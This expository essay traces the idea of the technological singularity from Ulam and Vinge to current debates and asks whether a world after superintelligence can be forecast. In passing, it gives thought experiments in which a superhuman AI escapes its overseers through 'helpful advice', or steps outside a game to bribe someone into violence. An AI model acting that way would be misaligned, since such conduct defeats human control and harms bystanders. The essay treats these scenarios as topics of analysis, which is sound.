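# AI progress as a gradual singularity, and whether post-human intelligence can be forecast

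## What the word "singularity" means

The technological singularity is a supposed transition in which minds greater than human ones, most likely artificial intelligence (AI) systems, come to drive technological change. Some writers use the term for an event with a date, others for a long acceleration that is already under way, and many for the point past which forecasting stops working. The idea developed among mathematicians and science-fiction writers and has since spread beyond them. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*).

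People who agree with Clark often add that nobody can know what comes after minds greater than ours. This is a separate claim about what anyone can know, whereas Clark's is about the course of events. The two are easy to confuse because the word "singularity" has long been used for both.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a definite value, as 1/x does at x = 0. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the term to human history in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (1958). In one sentence, he recalls a conversation with von Neumann about technology's ever faster progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Ulam does not mention thinking machines or give a date there, and he does not say which of the two men chose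 the word.

The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, each machine would build a better one, in an "intelligence explosion". Good declined to speculate about how the later machines would work: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

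Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the two ideas. By his own account in *Singularity*, an entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He followed it in January 1983 with a short piece in the magazine *Omni* that compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, on his website, lists the piece as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." Later writers cite *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. It treats superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity and describes the event as "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge thought von Neumann had still had normal progress in mind. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, kept in Elon University's collection of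 old predictions, Vinge explained the name by saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

### Schools, claims and varieties

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so much that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, complained about "Singularity paste" on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He sorted the discussion into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

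The school of accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that new technology speeds up further technological development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so one can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. The core claim of Vinge's event horizon school is that minds smarter than ours will make a future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that you would have to be as smart as such a mind to know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. The intelligence explosion is the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is that intelligence able to improve intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction,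 every improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges to superintelligence (minds vastly more powerful than human ones) before it meets any physical limit.

The core claims support one another, but the strong versions conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon, which rules out predictions about a world run by smarter minds. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, because minds that think at the speed of transistors would make progress faster than the old curve predicts. Yudkowsky says that all three strong claims tend to conflict but explains only these two conflicts. The third, between the event horizon and the intelligence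 explosion, is the mildest. The strong intelligence explosion predicts that superintelligence will quickly follow the first superhuman mind and improve up to the physical limits, and the strong event horizon rules out any such prediction. Someone could keep most of both claims by holding only that we cannot know what the new minds will *do*, while granting that they will keep improving.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had divided the idea differently in 1998, into three claims that a person can accept or reject separately. The first is that change will become extremely fast, which he called "verticality". The second is that there will be superintelligence, and the third is that people before the singularity cannot know what the world after it will be like. Vinge seemed to hold all three, but Bostrom doubted the third. If only the first two came true, people could disagree about whether there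 had been no singularity or there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom thought this question was purely verbal, but worth settling so that people would stop talking past each other. His division is more useful than the schools for distinguishing a gradual singularity from an unforecastable one, because a person can accept one claim without accepting a whole outlook.

Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature, some of which hardly belong to the same category. One is a transformation, or "phase transition", such as posthuman or artificial minds succeeding humanity. Another is a prediction horizon, the point in the future beyond which forecasts do no better than guesses. Unlike the transformation, this horizon depends on the forecaster, so it can lie at different distances for different people. A third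 is an inflexion point, when technological development is fastest, just before it begins to slow. Sandberg shows how this could happen if the stock of useful facts is finite. Knowledge may then grow in proportion to both what people already know and what they have left to find, so growth peaks when they have found half. Yudkowsky objected to the inflexion-point definition because it has no premises or conclusion to argue about.

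Sandberg had found the same confusion earlier. In an entry on the Transhuman Page's *The Singularity*, he wrote that there was "no clear definition" and then gave two: change too fast for us to imagine its results, and the time of fastest development. Academic authors have not agreed on a definition since. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separates a loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He then adopts a moderate sense that amounts to Good's intelligence explosion. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) refers to "an event or phase", which leaves open whether it happens all at once.

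### Three shapes of growth

Much of the dispute turns on words for growth that everyday speech treats as synonyms for "very fast".

*Exponential growth* has a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. The tenth year adds 512, one more than the previous nine years combined, and the eleventh year likewise adds one more than the first ten. A graph of the ten years seems to bend sharply upward around year seven or eight. On a graph of twenty years, the bend appears around year seventeen, because its position depends on the graph's scale. People living through such growth would always see more change in recent years than in all earlier history, but they couldn't identify a year when it began because the quantity doubles every year.

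In *faster-than-exponential growth*, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Chalmers quotes a 1996 example from Yudkowsky in which computer speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and then AI systems running on those computers become the designers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The periods add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would have to happen in that time. The tenth would come about a day and a half before the end.

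Shrinking doubling times do not always lead to a finite date at which the quantity becomes infinite. If successive doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total time grows without limit, so the quantity stays finite at every moment. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", as Sandberg sets it out, describes roughly this kind of growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. In the simplest growth model that Sandberg discusses, knowledge grows exponentially if it increases in proportion to its current level, but becomes infinite at a finite date if it increases in proportion to any power of that level greater than one.

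In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve of this sort to two thousand years of human population and found that it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was mostly a joke, but the fit was good at the time. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, the real population left the curve around 2000 because the model does not account for finite resources. The date passed last month. Sandberg does not think such failures make these models worthless. He quotes work on critical points that treats an infinity in the equations as a sign that another regime must take over before then, though the equations cannot show what that regime will be.

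A *discontinuity* is a jump that takes a measured quantity far above its previous trend in one step. If a yearly series runs 1, 2, 4, 8, the trend puts the next value at 16. If the next value is instead 256, the quantity has reached that level four years earlier than the trend would have. It could then go back to doubling every year, to 512 and 1,024.

Speed and discontinuity are therefore separate matters. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, a takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) can be continuous and still become extremely fast. The researcher Paul Christiano's "slow takeoff" ends in the same kind of runaway curve as von Foerster's. Whether growth looks discontinuous also depends on how often it is measured. An observer who checked Yudkowsky's speeding-up computers once a year would record a doubling at the end of year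 two, another at the end of year three, and no finite speed at the end of year four. The yearly record would show a break, even though the underlying process followed one rule throughout.

### Break or trend, forecastable or not

Whether a change is gradual or abrupt does not determine whether it can be forecast. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, comes close to assuming that only gradual change is predictable when he defends treating AI as a "normal technology" unless and until some discontinuity arrives, perhaps through AI systems that do the research behind better AI systems. This is sensible as a working rule, but there are exceptions of both kinds. Steadily cooled water begins to turn to ice at zero degrees, an abrupt change that anyone with a thermometer can see coming. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recalls the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's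 "singular points", such as a ridge where a tiny push decides which of two valleys an object will roll into. The object rolls smoothly, but it is impossible to predict which valley it will reach.

These two questions allow four possible positions. "Forecastable" here refers to what comes after greater-than-human minds, or after a long period of the acceleration.

| | Forecastable, at least in outline | Not forecastable |
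|---|---|---|
| **Break** | Yudkowsky's strong intelligence explosion, a sudden ascent with a stated end point | Vinge in 1993, with the old rules gone "perhaps in the blink of an eye" |
| **Trend** | Kurzweil, who extends smooth curves into the future | The view that ordinary progress already outruns prediction |

The lower right cell, for the view that the singularity is happening gradually and nobody can know what follows, has the fewest famous names. SF Encyclopedia reports the view that past versions of our own culture could not have predicted our present life, with its internet and phones. Von Neumann may belong in this cell too. Looking back in 2001, Vinge took him to mean that technological progress alone, without any superhuman mind, would make the situation unknowable, although Ulam's word "singularity" suggests something more abrupt. Anyone who holds this position needs separate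 arguments that the change is gradual and that its outcome is unknowable.

These categories simplify the views of the people in them. Vinge thought that what follows the singularity was unknowable, but he was willing to estimate when it would happen. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil's date, according to LessWrong's entry on the singularity, is 2045. It is possible to know either the date or roughly what will follow without knowing the other.

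Clark uses Vinge's vocabulary, but his method is much closer to Kurzweil's. In his Bangkok speech, "Inside the Event Horizon", he quotes Vinge on discarding our models, then predicts that science as a whole will speed up. Five months earlier, in *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) had asked how to get his mind right "with living through the singularity" and then offered a timetable. He predicted that humans and an AI system would together make a Nobel-worthy discovery in April 2027, that two-legged robots would start useful work alongside tradespeople in April 2028, and that AI systems would design their own successors by December 2028.

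## Whether a lesser mind can predict a greater one

Most of the case for the unpredictability claim, that people before the singularity cannot know what the world after it will be like, goes back to Vinge's 1993 paper. Vinge argued largely by analogy and did not number his steps. Put in order, they come to something like this:

1. Technology will create minds more intelligent than any human.
2. From then on those minds will drive progress, and they will create still more intelligent minds.
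3. They will have ideas that no human could have had.
4. They will act on these ideas faster than humans can revise their picture of the world.
5. People forecast the future of a society with models of what drives it, and in all their models human minds do the driving, at human speed.
6. So once such minds exist, the models fail, and humans cannot know what the world will be like.

Vinge barely states premise 5, though his argument relies heavily on it. It is also not quite true, since we can model how fast a rocket can go without modeling a human mind. Premises 3 and 4 support the conclusion separately. Premise 3 is about depth, because the new minds think of things we cannot. Premise 4 is about speed, which would make prediction difficult even if the new minds were no deeper than ours.

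Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that surpasses ours only in speed. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house and able to communicate only with masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Over a few such years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to escape. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, but he illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at very high speed. Presumably, a thousand years of dog life would not add up to any human insight, though Vinge allowed that a cleverly rewired dog might be different. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence considered only the weak form, and that the best guesses about the later world would come from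 thinking about the strong form.

If a greater mind were merely faster than ours, people could understand its thoughts, but only after a delay. A mind running a million times faster than ours would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. Nobody would have time to read all its notes, but a person could follow any one page of them. Slowing the machine down would reduce the delay, but it wouldn't help with depth, meaning thoughts beyond human understanding, just as a dog understands a conversation no better at half speed. If the singularity is gradual, so that greater minds arrive over decades and the world changes no faster than people can keep up with, then premise 4 is false, and anyone who still holds that nobody can know what follows must argue from depth alone.

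Vinge's evidence for depth comes largely from fiction. He reports that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to write specific stories about what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their most extravagant inventions millions of years ahead, but now even an empire confined to the solar system seemed to belong to a time after humans. Vinge had experienced the same difficulty. After the magazine *Analog* printed his story "Bookworm, Run!" in 1966, he tried to write a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor, John Campbell, turned it down, telling him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account of the rejection opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment.

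This is convincing as testimony, but it concerns an unusual task. A novelist writing a superhuman character has to supply the character's ideas, which forecasters often don't need to do. Someone who could not invent a great physicist's next theory may still correctly predict that she will publish one.

### A proof and its reach

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to turn the argument from depth into a theorem. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) calls an intelligent system unpredictable if people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" the particular steps it will take to pursue its objectives, even when they know its final goals. He argues as follows. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. She can then make the same decisions by following her predictions, which makes her as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence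 is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false. Yudkowsky had already made this point in his summary of the event horizon school for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He used the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, and argued that to know where it would move, you must play at its level.

Let S(x) be what the superintelligence does in situation x, and P(x) what the person predicts it will do. If P(x) = S(x) in every situation, the person can perform exactly as well as the machine by acting on P. Since she cannot perform as well, P(x) must differ from S(x) in *at least one* situation. This proof rules out a perfect record of prediction, but it doesn't show how often the predictor is wrong.

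A club player may well predict most of a chess champion's moves and still be a much weaker player. Many of the moves are obvious recaptures or standard openings, so suppose she can guess nineteen out of twenty. If she plays her own guesses, she will depart from the champion's choice about twice in a forty-move game, and two errors are usually enough to lose to a champion.

The step from "can predict" to "can do" also contains an assumption about time. Someone who could work out each of the machine's moves, but needed a year for each, would not be its equal at the board. The proof therefore leaves open the possibility that people could understand every decision of a merely faster mind, too late to use the knowledge. Nor does it cover a person who runs a copy of the program and reads off the answer. Yampolskiy cites Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, according to which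 complex behaviour of some programs can only be found by running them. This excludes shortcuts but not copies. (A copy of a superintelligence is of course another superintelligence, so the method is less reassuring than it sounds.)

Being unable to predict someone's actions is also weak evidence that they are smarter. Two equally good chess players cannot predict each other's moves. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, another Arbital entry, points out that an AI less competent than a human overall may still be unpredictable, because it may search through possibilities that humans handle badly. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things are of this kind. People have always lived among agents whose particular actions they could not foresee, so unpredictable actions alone do not make the future after the singularity a special case.

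Yampolskiy says that his result rules out only perfect predictions, not ones that are merely better than random, and that the limit matters most for very intelligent systems in unfamiliar domains. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that the predictor's surprise should be roughly proportional to the difference in intelligence. He is less careful when he concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. His proof concerns only which actions a machine takes, but safety depends on what those actions lead to, and a machine could reach a harmless result by a route that nobody foresaw.

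### Predicting the result without the moves

The main reply to Vinge starts from the distinction between predicting actions and predicting outcomes. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Arbital later named the resulting state of mind "Vingean uncertainty". As we consider more intelligent programs, we become less confident about their exact actions but more confident about the outcomes. Deep Blue's programmers could not know its moves in advance once they had made it better at chess than themselves, but they still knew that it would try to win and roughly how it chose its moves.

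Chess ratings allow one to put numbers on this. On the Elo scale, if the stronger player leads by D points, the expected score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

When two players have equal ratings, D is 0 and E is 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives an E of 10/11, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. At 1,200 points the exponent is −3, so E is 1/1.001, or about 0.999, and the weaker player should expect about one point in a thousand games.

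Suppose the weaker player tries to predict, before a game, who will win and what her opponent's twentieth move will be. Against an equal, she can only guess at the winner. Against someone 1,200 points stronger, she can name the winner with near certainty, but her guess about the twentieth move will, if anything, be worse. The third decimal place of the predicted score may be unreliable, because players so far apart seldom meet in rated games and the formula has to extrapolate, but a large gap in strength still makes the winner easier to predict.

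You can know more about how a game will end than about the moves that lead there. Arbital explains this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. In each position, you estimate how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. You expect a different result against each opponent, even though your predictions for each move are the same. Suppose that in every position you assign a total probability of 5% to moves that would lose. Over forty moves, RandomBlue has about a 13% chance (0.95^40) of avoiding them all, so it will probably lose. Deep Blue will hardly ever play such a move, although you gave it the same odds.

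The difference comes from your belief, which is not on the list, that Deep Blue chooses a move *because* it wins. This belief also changes how you should react to a surprise. If RandomBlue makes a move that you thought very unlikely, you have probably been lucky, and you expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue makes the same move, you have probably overlooked something, and your prospects have got worse. The gap between the two kinds of belief exists only because you lack the computing power to trace every line of play yourself.

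A greater mind with a known aim can make some features of the future easier to predict, because it will overcome obstacles that would have stopped us. Depth alone therefore does not make the future unknowable. If we know that a very capable agent wants a bridge across a river and has the means to build it, we can be more confident that the bridge will be built than if a village committee wanted it, but less confident about its design.

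### Where the comparison with chess stops

Chess is an easy case for prediction, though, because the weaker player knows what her opponent wants, which moves are legal and what ends the game. She also has the opponent's rating, which summarises hundreds of past games, whereas no comparable record exists for minds greater than ours.

Yudkowsky illustrates the contrast with a novice who plays against a powerful chess program. On the board, the program is "cognitively uncontainable" for the novice, who cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind. In the wider world he can contain it easily, because he knows that it will not upset the board, and his confident forecast of defeat depends on knowing this. In tic-tac-toe, a smaller game, the program would have no advantage, because anyone who knows the basic strategies can draw against a perfect player. This is a counterexample to Yampolskiy's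 rule that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence. But Yudkowsky warns that every game takes place inside the real world. A sufficiently capable tic-tac-toe machine might turn some of its transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

The forecaster may not know the rules that a solution depends on. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. This person would understand a proposal to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But they could not have imagined an air conditioner, or recognised a sketch of one as a solution, because it relies on facts that nobody knew at the time. Yudkowsky calls this *strong* uncontainability, and thinks the twenty-first century as a whole is strongly uncontainable to the eleventh.

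Yampolskiy also notes that in most real cases people know a system's overall aim only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". We learn very little from a prediction that a vastly capable agent will achieve such an aim. Even when the aim is precise, the steps toward it can affect people, whereas a chess player does not mind which pawns she loses on the way to the result. For example, a forecaster might correctly predict that a superintelligence told to end a disease will end it, without predicting whether the patients will survive. Which events count as results rather than moves depends on which features of the future people care about, and they care about a great many.

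Some predictions about a smarter agent are still possible. In an example from Arbital, explorers find a giant alien machine whose purpose they don't know. They see metal pipes and superconducting cables, and infer that the builders wanted to keep shapes stable and move electrical energy efficiently. Almost any goal requires energy, so one can predict some of an agent's intermediate aims without knowing its final one. Knowledge of well-understood domains also puts bounds on what an agent can do. In his literature review, Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's view that even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. He also gives a counterargument: people in the tenth century could not correctly bound what the twentieth would be able to do, so it would be strange if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

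Both points seem right, and they apply to different subjects. Humans have measured chemistry precisely and know why its rules hold, but in human psychology, clever people keep discovering unexpected ways to influence others. Unfortunately, the questions people most want answered about a world run by greater minds, such as who will hold power and whether anyone will be happy, look much more like psychology than chemistry.

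### The symposium of 1998

Many of these arguments first appeared together in 1998. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Vinge was used to audiences who doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, but these critics mostly objected instead to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

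Bostrom, who had separated unpredictability from the other parts of Vinge's idea, thought people underrated how strong a claim it was. It means that we *cannot* know what the later world will be like, not just that we know little about it now. If nobody can anticipate what present actions will lead to after the singularity, nobody has grounds for trying to make it turn out well. Yet Vinge himself had written that "we are the initiators" and have the freedom to set initial conditions. He compared this to starting an avalanche, where small things matter but it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

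This objection shows that the claim has unwelcome consequences, but the claim could still be true, and we could be helpless. Evidence against it has to come from Bostrom's examples of things he thought people could predict. He expected a superintelligence to send out a wave of colonisation in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He rather doubted that several independent agents would compete, but if they did, he thought economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable.

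His most ambitious suggestion was the "track hypothesis". Humans will create the superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence what it values. Its technology will be powerful enough to make the world conform to those values, so predicting the outcome means working out which values its creators will have. Bostrom thought there would be fairly few plausible candidates, those that many of the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each candidate defines an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever the value favours. Once events are on a track towards an attractor, they continue until they reach it. If the value is pleasure, for instance, matter would gradually be arranged to hold the greatest amount of pleasure.

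The track hypothesis is ingenious, but it works only if every step in its argument is right. Bostrom granted that a serious mistake could produce a machine with unintended values. He also thought a superintelligence whose only purpose was to make as many park benches as possible was perfectly conceivable, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. But someone could build one by mistake, and if mistakes are likely, a forecast has to cover the far larger set of values that a faulty process might produce, not just the few that influential people hold. Bostrom conceded that even if we knew the right value, it might be hard to calculate which arrangement of matter would maximise it, or to imagine life in the resulting world. His hypothesis therefore works better as a conditional forecast (given these values, expect this sort of end) than as a forecast of what will happen, though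 a conditional forecast still gives people a reason to try to influence the outcome.

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and pointed out that a prediction need not be certain. We only need reasons to think some futures are more likely than others. At the very least, physics rules out some futures, such as any in which people send signals faster than light. Such limits can also follow from what is already known. The 1982 proof that no device can copy an unknown quantum state used only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that even superhumans could not attain.

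Vinge had compared humans faced with posthumans to goldfish faced with humans. Hanson, an economist, doubted that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with each one incomprehensible to those well below it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought about anything, whereas humans have general language and fairly mature sciences of mind. Even a very stupid computer can understand almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail, and groups of people understand things that no member understands alone. Hanson therefore expected our view of the future to fade "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stop at a wall as Vinge believed.

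This is a good answer to the claim that superhumans would be incomprehensible, but a weaker one to the claim that they would be unforeseeable. Yudkowsky's eleventh-century householder had general language and could think abstractly, and with patient teaching would have come to understand the air conditioner, but these abilities would not have helped anyone in the eleventh century predict it. Hanson's fog is still a better image than Vinge's wall, because nothing in the comparison suggests a date at which foresight suddenly drops to zero, though foresight could still be very limited.

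Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. That intuition still led him to support the strong version of unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more "level-headed view" increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human being. Most of what goes on in human minds is already unconscious, and the superhuman might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, who makes ordinary-looking decisions using vast amounts of information sorted below the level of awareness, a creature humans could imagine without much trouble.

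For the debate, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a while longer, and that it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". "Less understandable" is a weaker claim than "unknowable" because it allows for partial understanding. Vinge also said that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that such speculation would be a matter of life and death if the takeoff was soft (slow). Speculation could hardly matter that much if it never yielded any knowledge.

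Hanson accepted the weaker wording and concluded that the real dispute was about how soon the change would come. In a message to the list on 7 September 1998, he wrote that most thoughtful people would find it very hard to envision what our descendants might become after another billion years of improving their technology. Vinge had compressed that billion years into a few. Hanson read him as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, while human brains ran at the same speed throughout. Since then, he added, computers had become enormously faster without much change in the rate of progress.

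After this exchange, little in the argument from depth applied only to the singularity. Vinge's remaining claim about depth was one of degree, and speed had become the main issue. Hanson's comparison is awkward for someone who expects a *gradual* singularity. The slower the change, the more the difficulty of foreseeing its outcome looks like the ordinary difficulty of long-range forecasting, which grows with distance and does not obviously need a special name.

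### What planning remains

Ordinary ignorance about the distant future still leaves room for preparation. Vinge himself recommended describing several scenarios that cannot all come true and looking for early symptoms that would tell them apart. In one of his scenarios, the singularity never happens because the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Every doubling of computing power would then add the same small amount of effectiveness, and attempts to build very large systems would keep failing because of their complexity. The symptom to watch was the way people made software. If programming remained a deterministic kind of engineering, Vinge would bet on that scenario. If the most powerful systems began to depend on non-deterministic, "biological" methods, he would expect the singularity. Today's neural networks, which people train on data rather than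 write line by line, are much closer to the biological description. Vinge could make this conditional bet without knowing anything about life after the singularity.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To show how this would affect decisions, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. In this scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the decision had been made within twenty-four hours, it would probably have been different and much riskier.

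If every process sped up equally, the same history would play out faster, but people do not speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology changes as much as it did over the century but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This is Vinge's argument from speed without the assumption that the new inventions are beyond human comprehension. It assumes only that there are too many of them to deal with in the hours available.

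They expect some of these inventions to be things nobody has thought of yet. Their list of dangers includes bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and destructive technologies that "we haven't yet concretely anticipated". Since nobody can write safety rules for a device they can't describe, a natural response is to wait. If people build superintelligent AI that shares their aims, it will understand the new dangers better than anyone does now, and they can leave the remaining problems to it.

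MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems and reject it for others. Some challenges will arrive before there is a superintelligence that anyone can trust with them. Others may arrive late but still need an early solution. Their examples are agreements to share power after AI has overtaken humans, and the reform of slow-moving institutions. While nobody knows which country or company will come out ahead, each has a reason to insure itself against losing by agreeing to share power, but the winner no longer has that reason once the outcome is known. By the same logic, a decision can safely wait if it will still be open when better advice is available, and if nobody is likely to gain the power to close it in the meantime. How to divide the benefits of some future medical discovery may be such a decision, but who controls the machines that make the discovery is not.

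The preparations MacAskill and Moorhouse propose for today differ in how much foresight they require. Early work on the legal status of digital beings, or on property claims in space, requires a fairly specific guess about what will matter. Most of their other proposals would be useful across a wide range of futures and don't depend on knowing which inventions will come. They want people to build AI tools that help groups reason and strike deals, to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use AI, and to spread understanding of the intelligence explosion so that decision-makers need less time to catch up. They also want the people with most power over AI to be competent and accountable, and they want to keep power from concentrating, for instance by distributing data centres and the supply chain for chips across democratic countries.

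Vinge worried about two states racing to build military superintelligence, each spying on the other and taking bigger risks as the race neared its end. Distributing data centres among several countries could prevent a tyranny, or it could equip them for such a race. Anyone who recommends it has to forecast which is more likely, but that forecast concerns how human governments will behave while they are still in charge.

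## The comparison with observers of evolution

People who doubt that anyone can foresee the world after the singularity often draw an analogy with the history of life. They argue that nobody watching apes a few million years ago would have predicted cities, so nobody today should expect to predict what greater minds will do. The analogy has two main forms. Vinge compares the speeds at which natural selection, humans and machines solve problems. Yudkowsky adds spectators who argue about what will happen next.

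In 1993, Vinge wrote that the evolutionary past was the best analogy he could see for the change machines would bring. Natural selection has to test each variation on living creatures. Animals can also invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can simulate the world in their heads and ask "what if", so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge concluded that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would take us as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

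Suppose natural selection needs a million years to solve some design problem. People, if they are a thousand times faster, would need a thousand years, and machines a thousand times faster than people would need one. Vinge gave no figure for the speedup from people to machines, though the comparison depends on its being large. When he asked himself what would happen a month or two after the singularity, he offered only the analogy, "The rise of humankind." To conclude from this analogy that the future is unpredictable, one has to ask what an observer on the slower side of the gap could have predicted, and Vinge's version includes no such observer.

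### Two agents who had never seen a mind

Yudkowsky introduced the observers in November 2008, while debating Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI might suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. Early in the debate, Yudkowsky repeated his objection to extending Moore's law past the arrival of superintelligence in *The Weak Inside View*. He then turned to the distant past to check whether he and Hanson at least agreed about that.

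Yudkowsky's essay *The First World Takeover* begins with nine billion years in which nothing much happened. A star that burned longer or brighter did not pass its qualities on to other stars, so the odds of what would form next stayed roughly the same. Then a molecule, or perhaps a cycle of chemicals, began to copy itself. As an illustration, Yudkowsky supposes that the first replicator had a 1 in 10^30 chance of forming and made ten billion copies. Copying alone would then raise the chance of coming across the pattern to 1 in 10^20. In his view, the errors in the copies mattered far more. Some faulty copies replicated better than the original and spread, and errors in copying those produced still better replicators, so for the first time a search was building on its own earlier results.

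Yudkowsky imagined a disembodied spirit who had watched all of this. No earlier trend pointed to life. The spirit might have expected the first replicator to fill its tidal pool and stop, and would have dismissed the idea of a squirrel as "insanity". Yudkowsky did not think he would have guessed better himself.

A few days later he wrote *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a dialogue set much closer to the present. Two agents have seen the whole history of the universe up to the first humans with language, but have never noticed an intelligence, including their own. The Believer thinks something important is about to happen, because natural selection takes hundreds of thousands of years to produce a new adaptation with many working parts, while these creatures can build on one another's efforts. The Skeptic supposes that this might make brains 50% faster than natural selection. They would then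 catch up with it in another eight billion years. The Believer has in mind a factor of a thousand, with brains designing whole machines in centuries.

The Skeptic objects that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years and have never done anything of the kind. The Believer replies that the first replicator had no precedent either. The Skeptic answers that everything since then shows that good designs take millions of years to find, and that these hominids have so far produced only a hand axe, which hardly compares with a dividing cell. The Skeptic adds that one might as well claim that a brain the size of a planet could produce a complex new design in a single day. The Believer thinks about it and gives it a ten percent chance, which the Skeptic finds hard to believe.

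The Skeptic also raises a practical objection. Cells build proteins with molecular machines called ribosomes, and brains have none, so the Skeptic asks how brains would make anything. The Believer replies, "They'll think of a way," and the Skeptic accuses the Believer of treating brains as "magic fairy dust". Pressed to name one factor that would make brains so fast, the Believer says "abstraction", which means that a brain can look at a few possible designs and learn something about the designs it hasn't tried. The Skeptic knows only searches that test every candidate, and asks whether this power works by clairvoyance or precognition.

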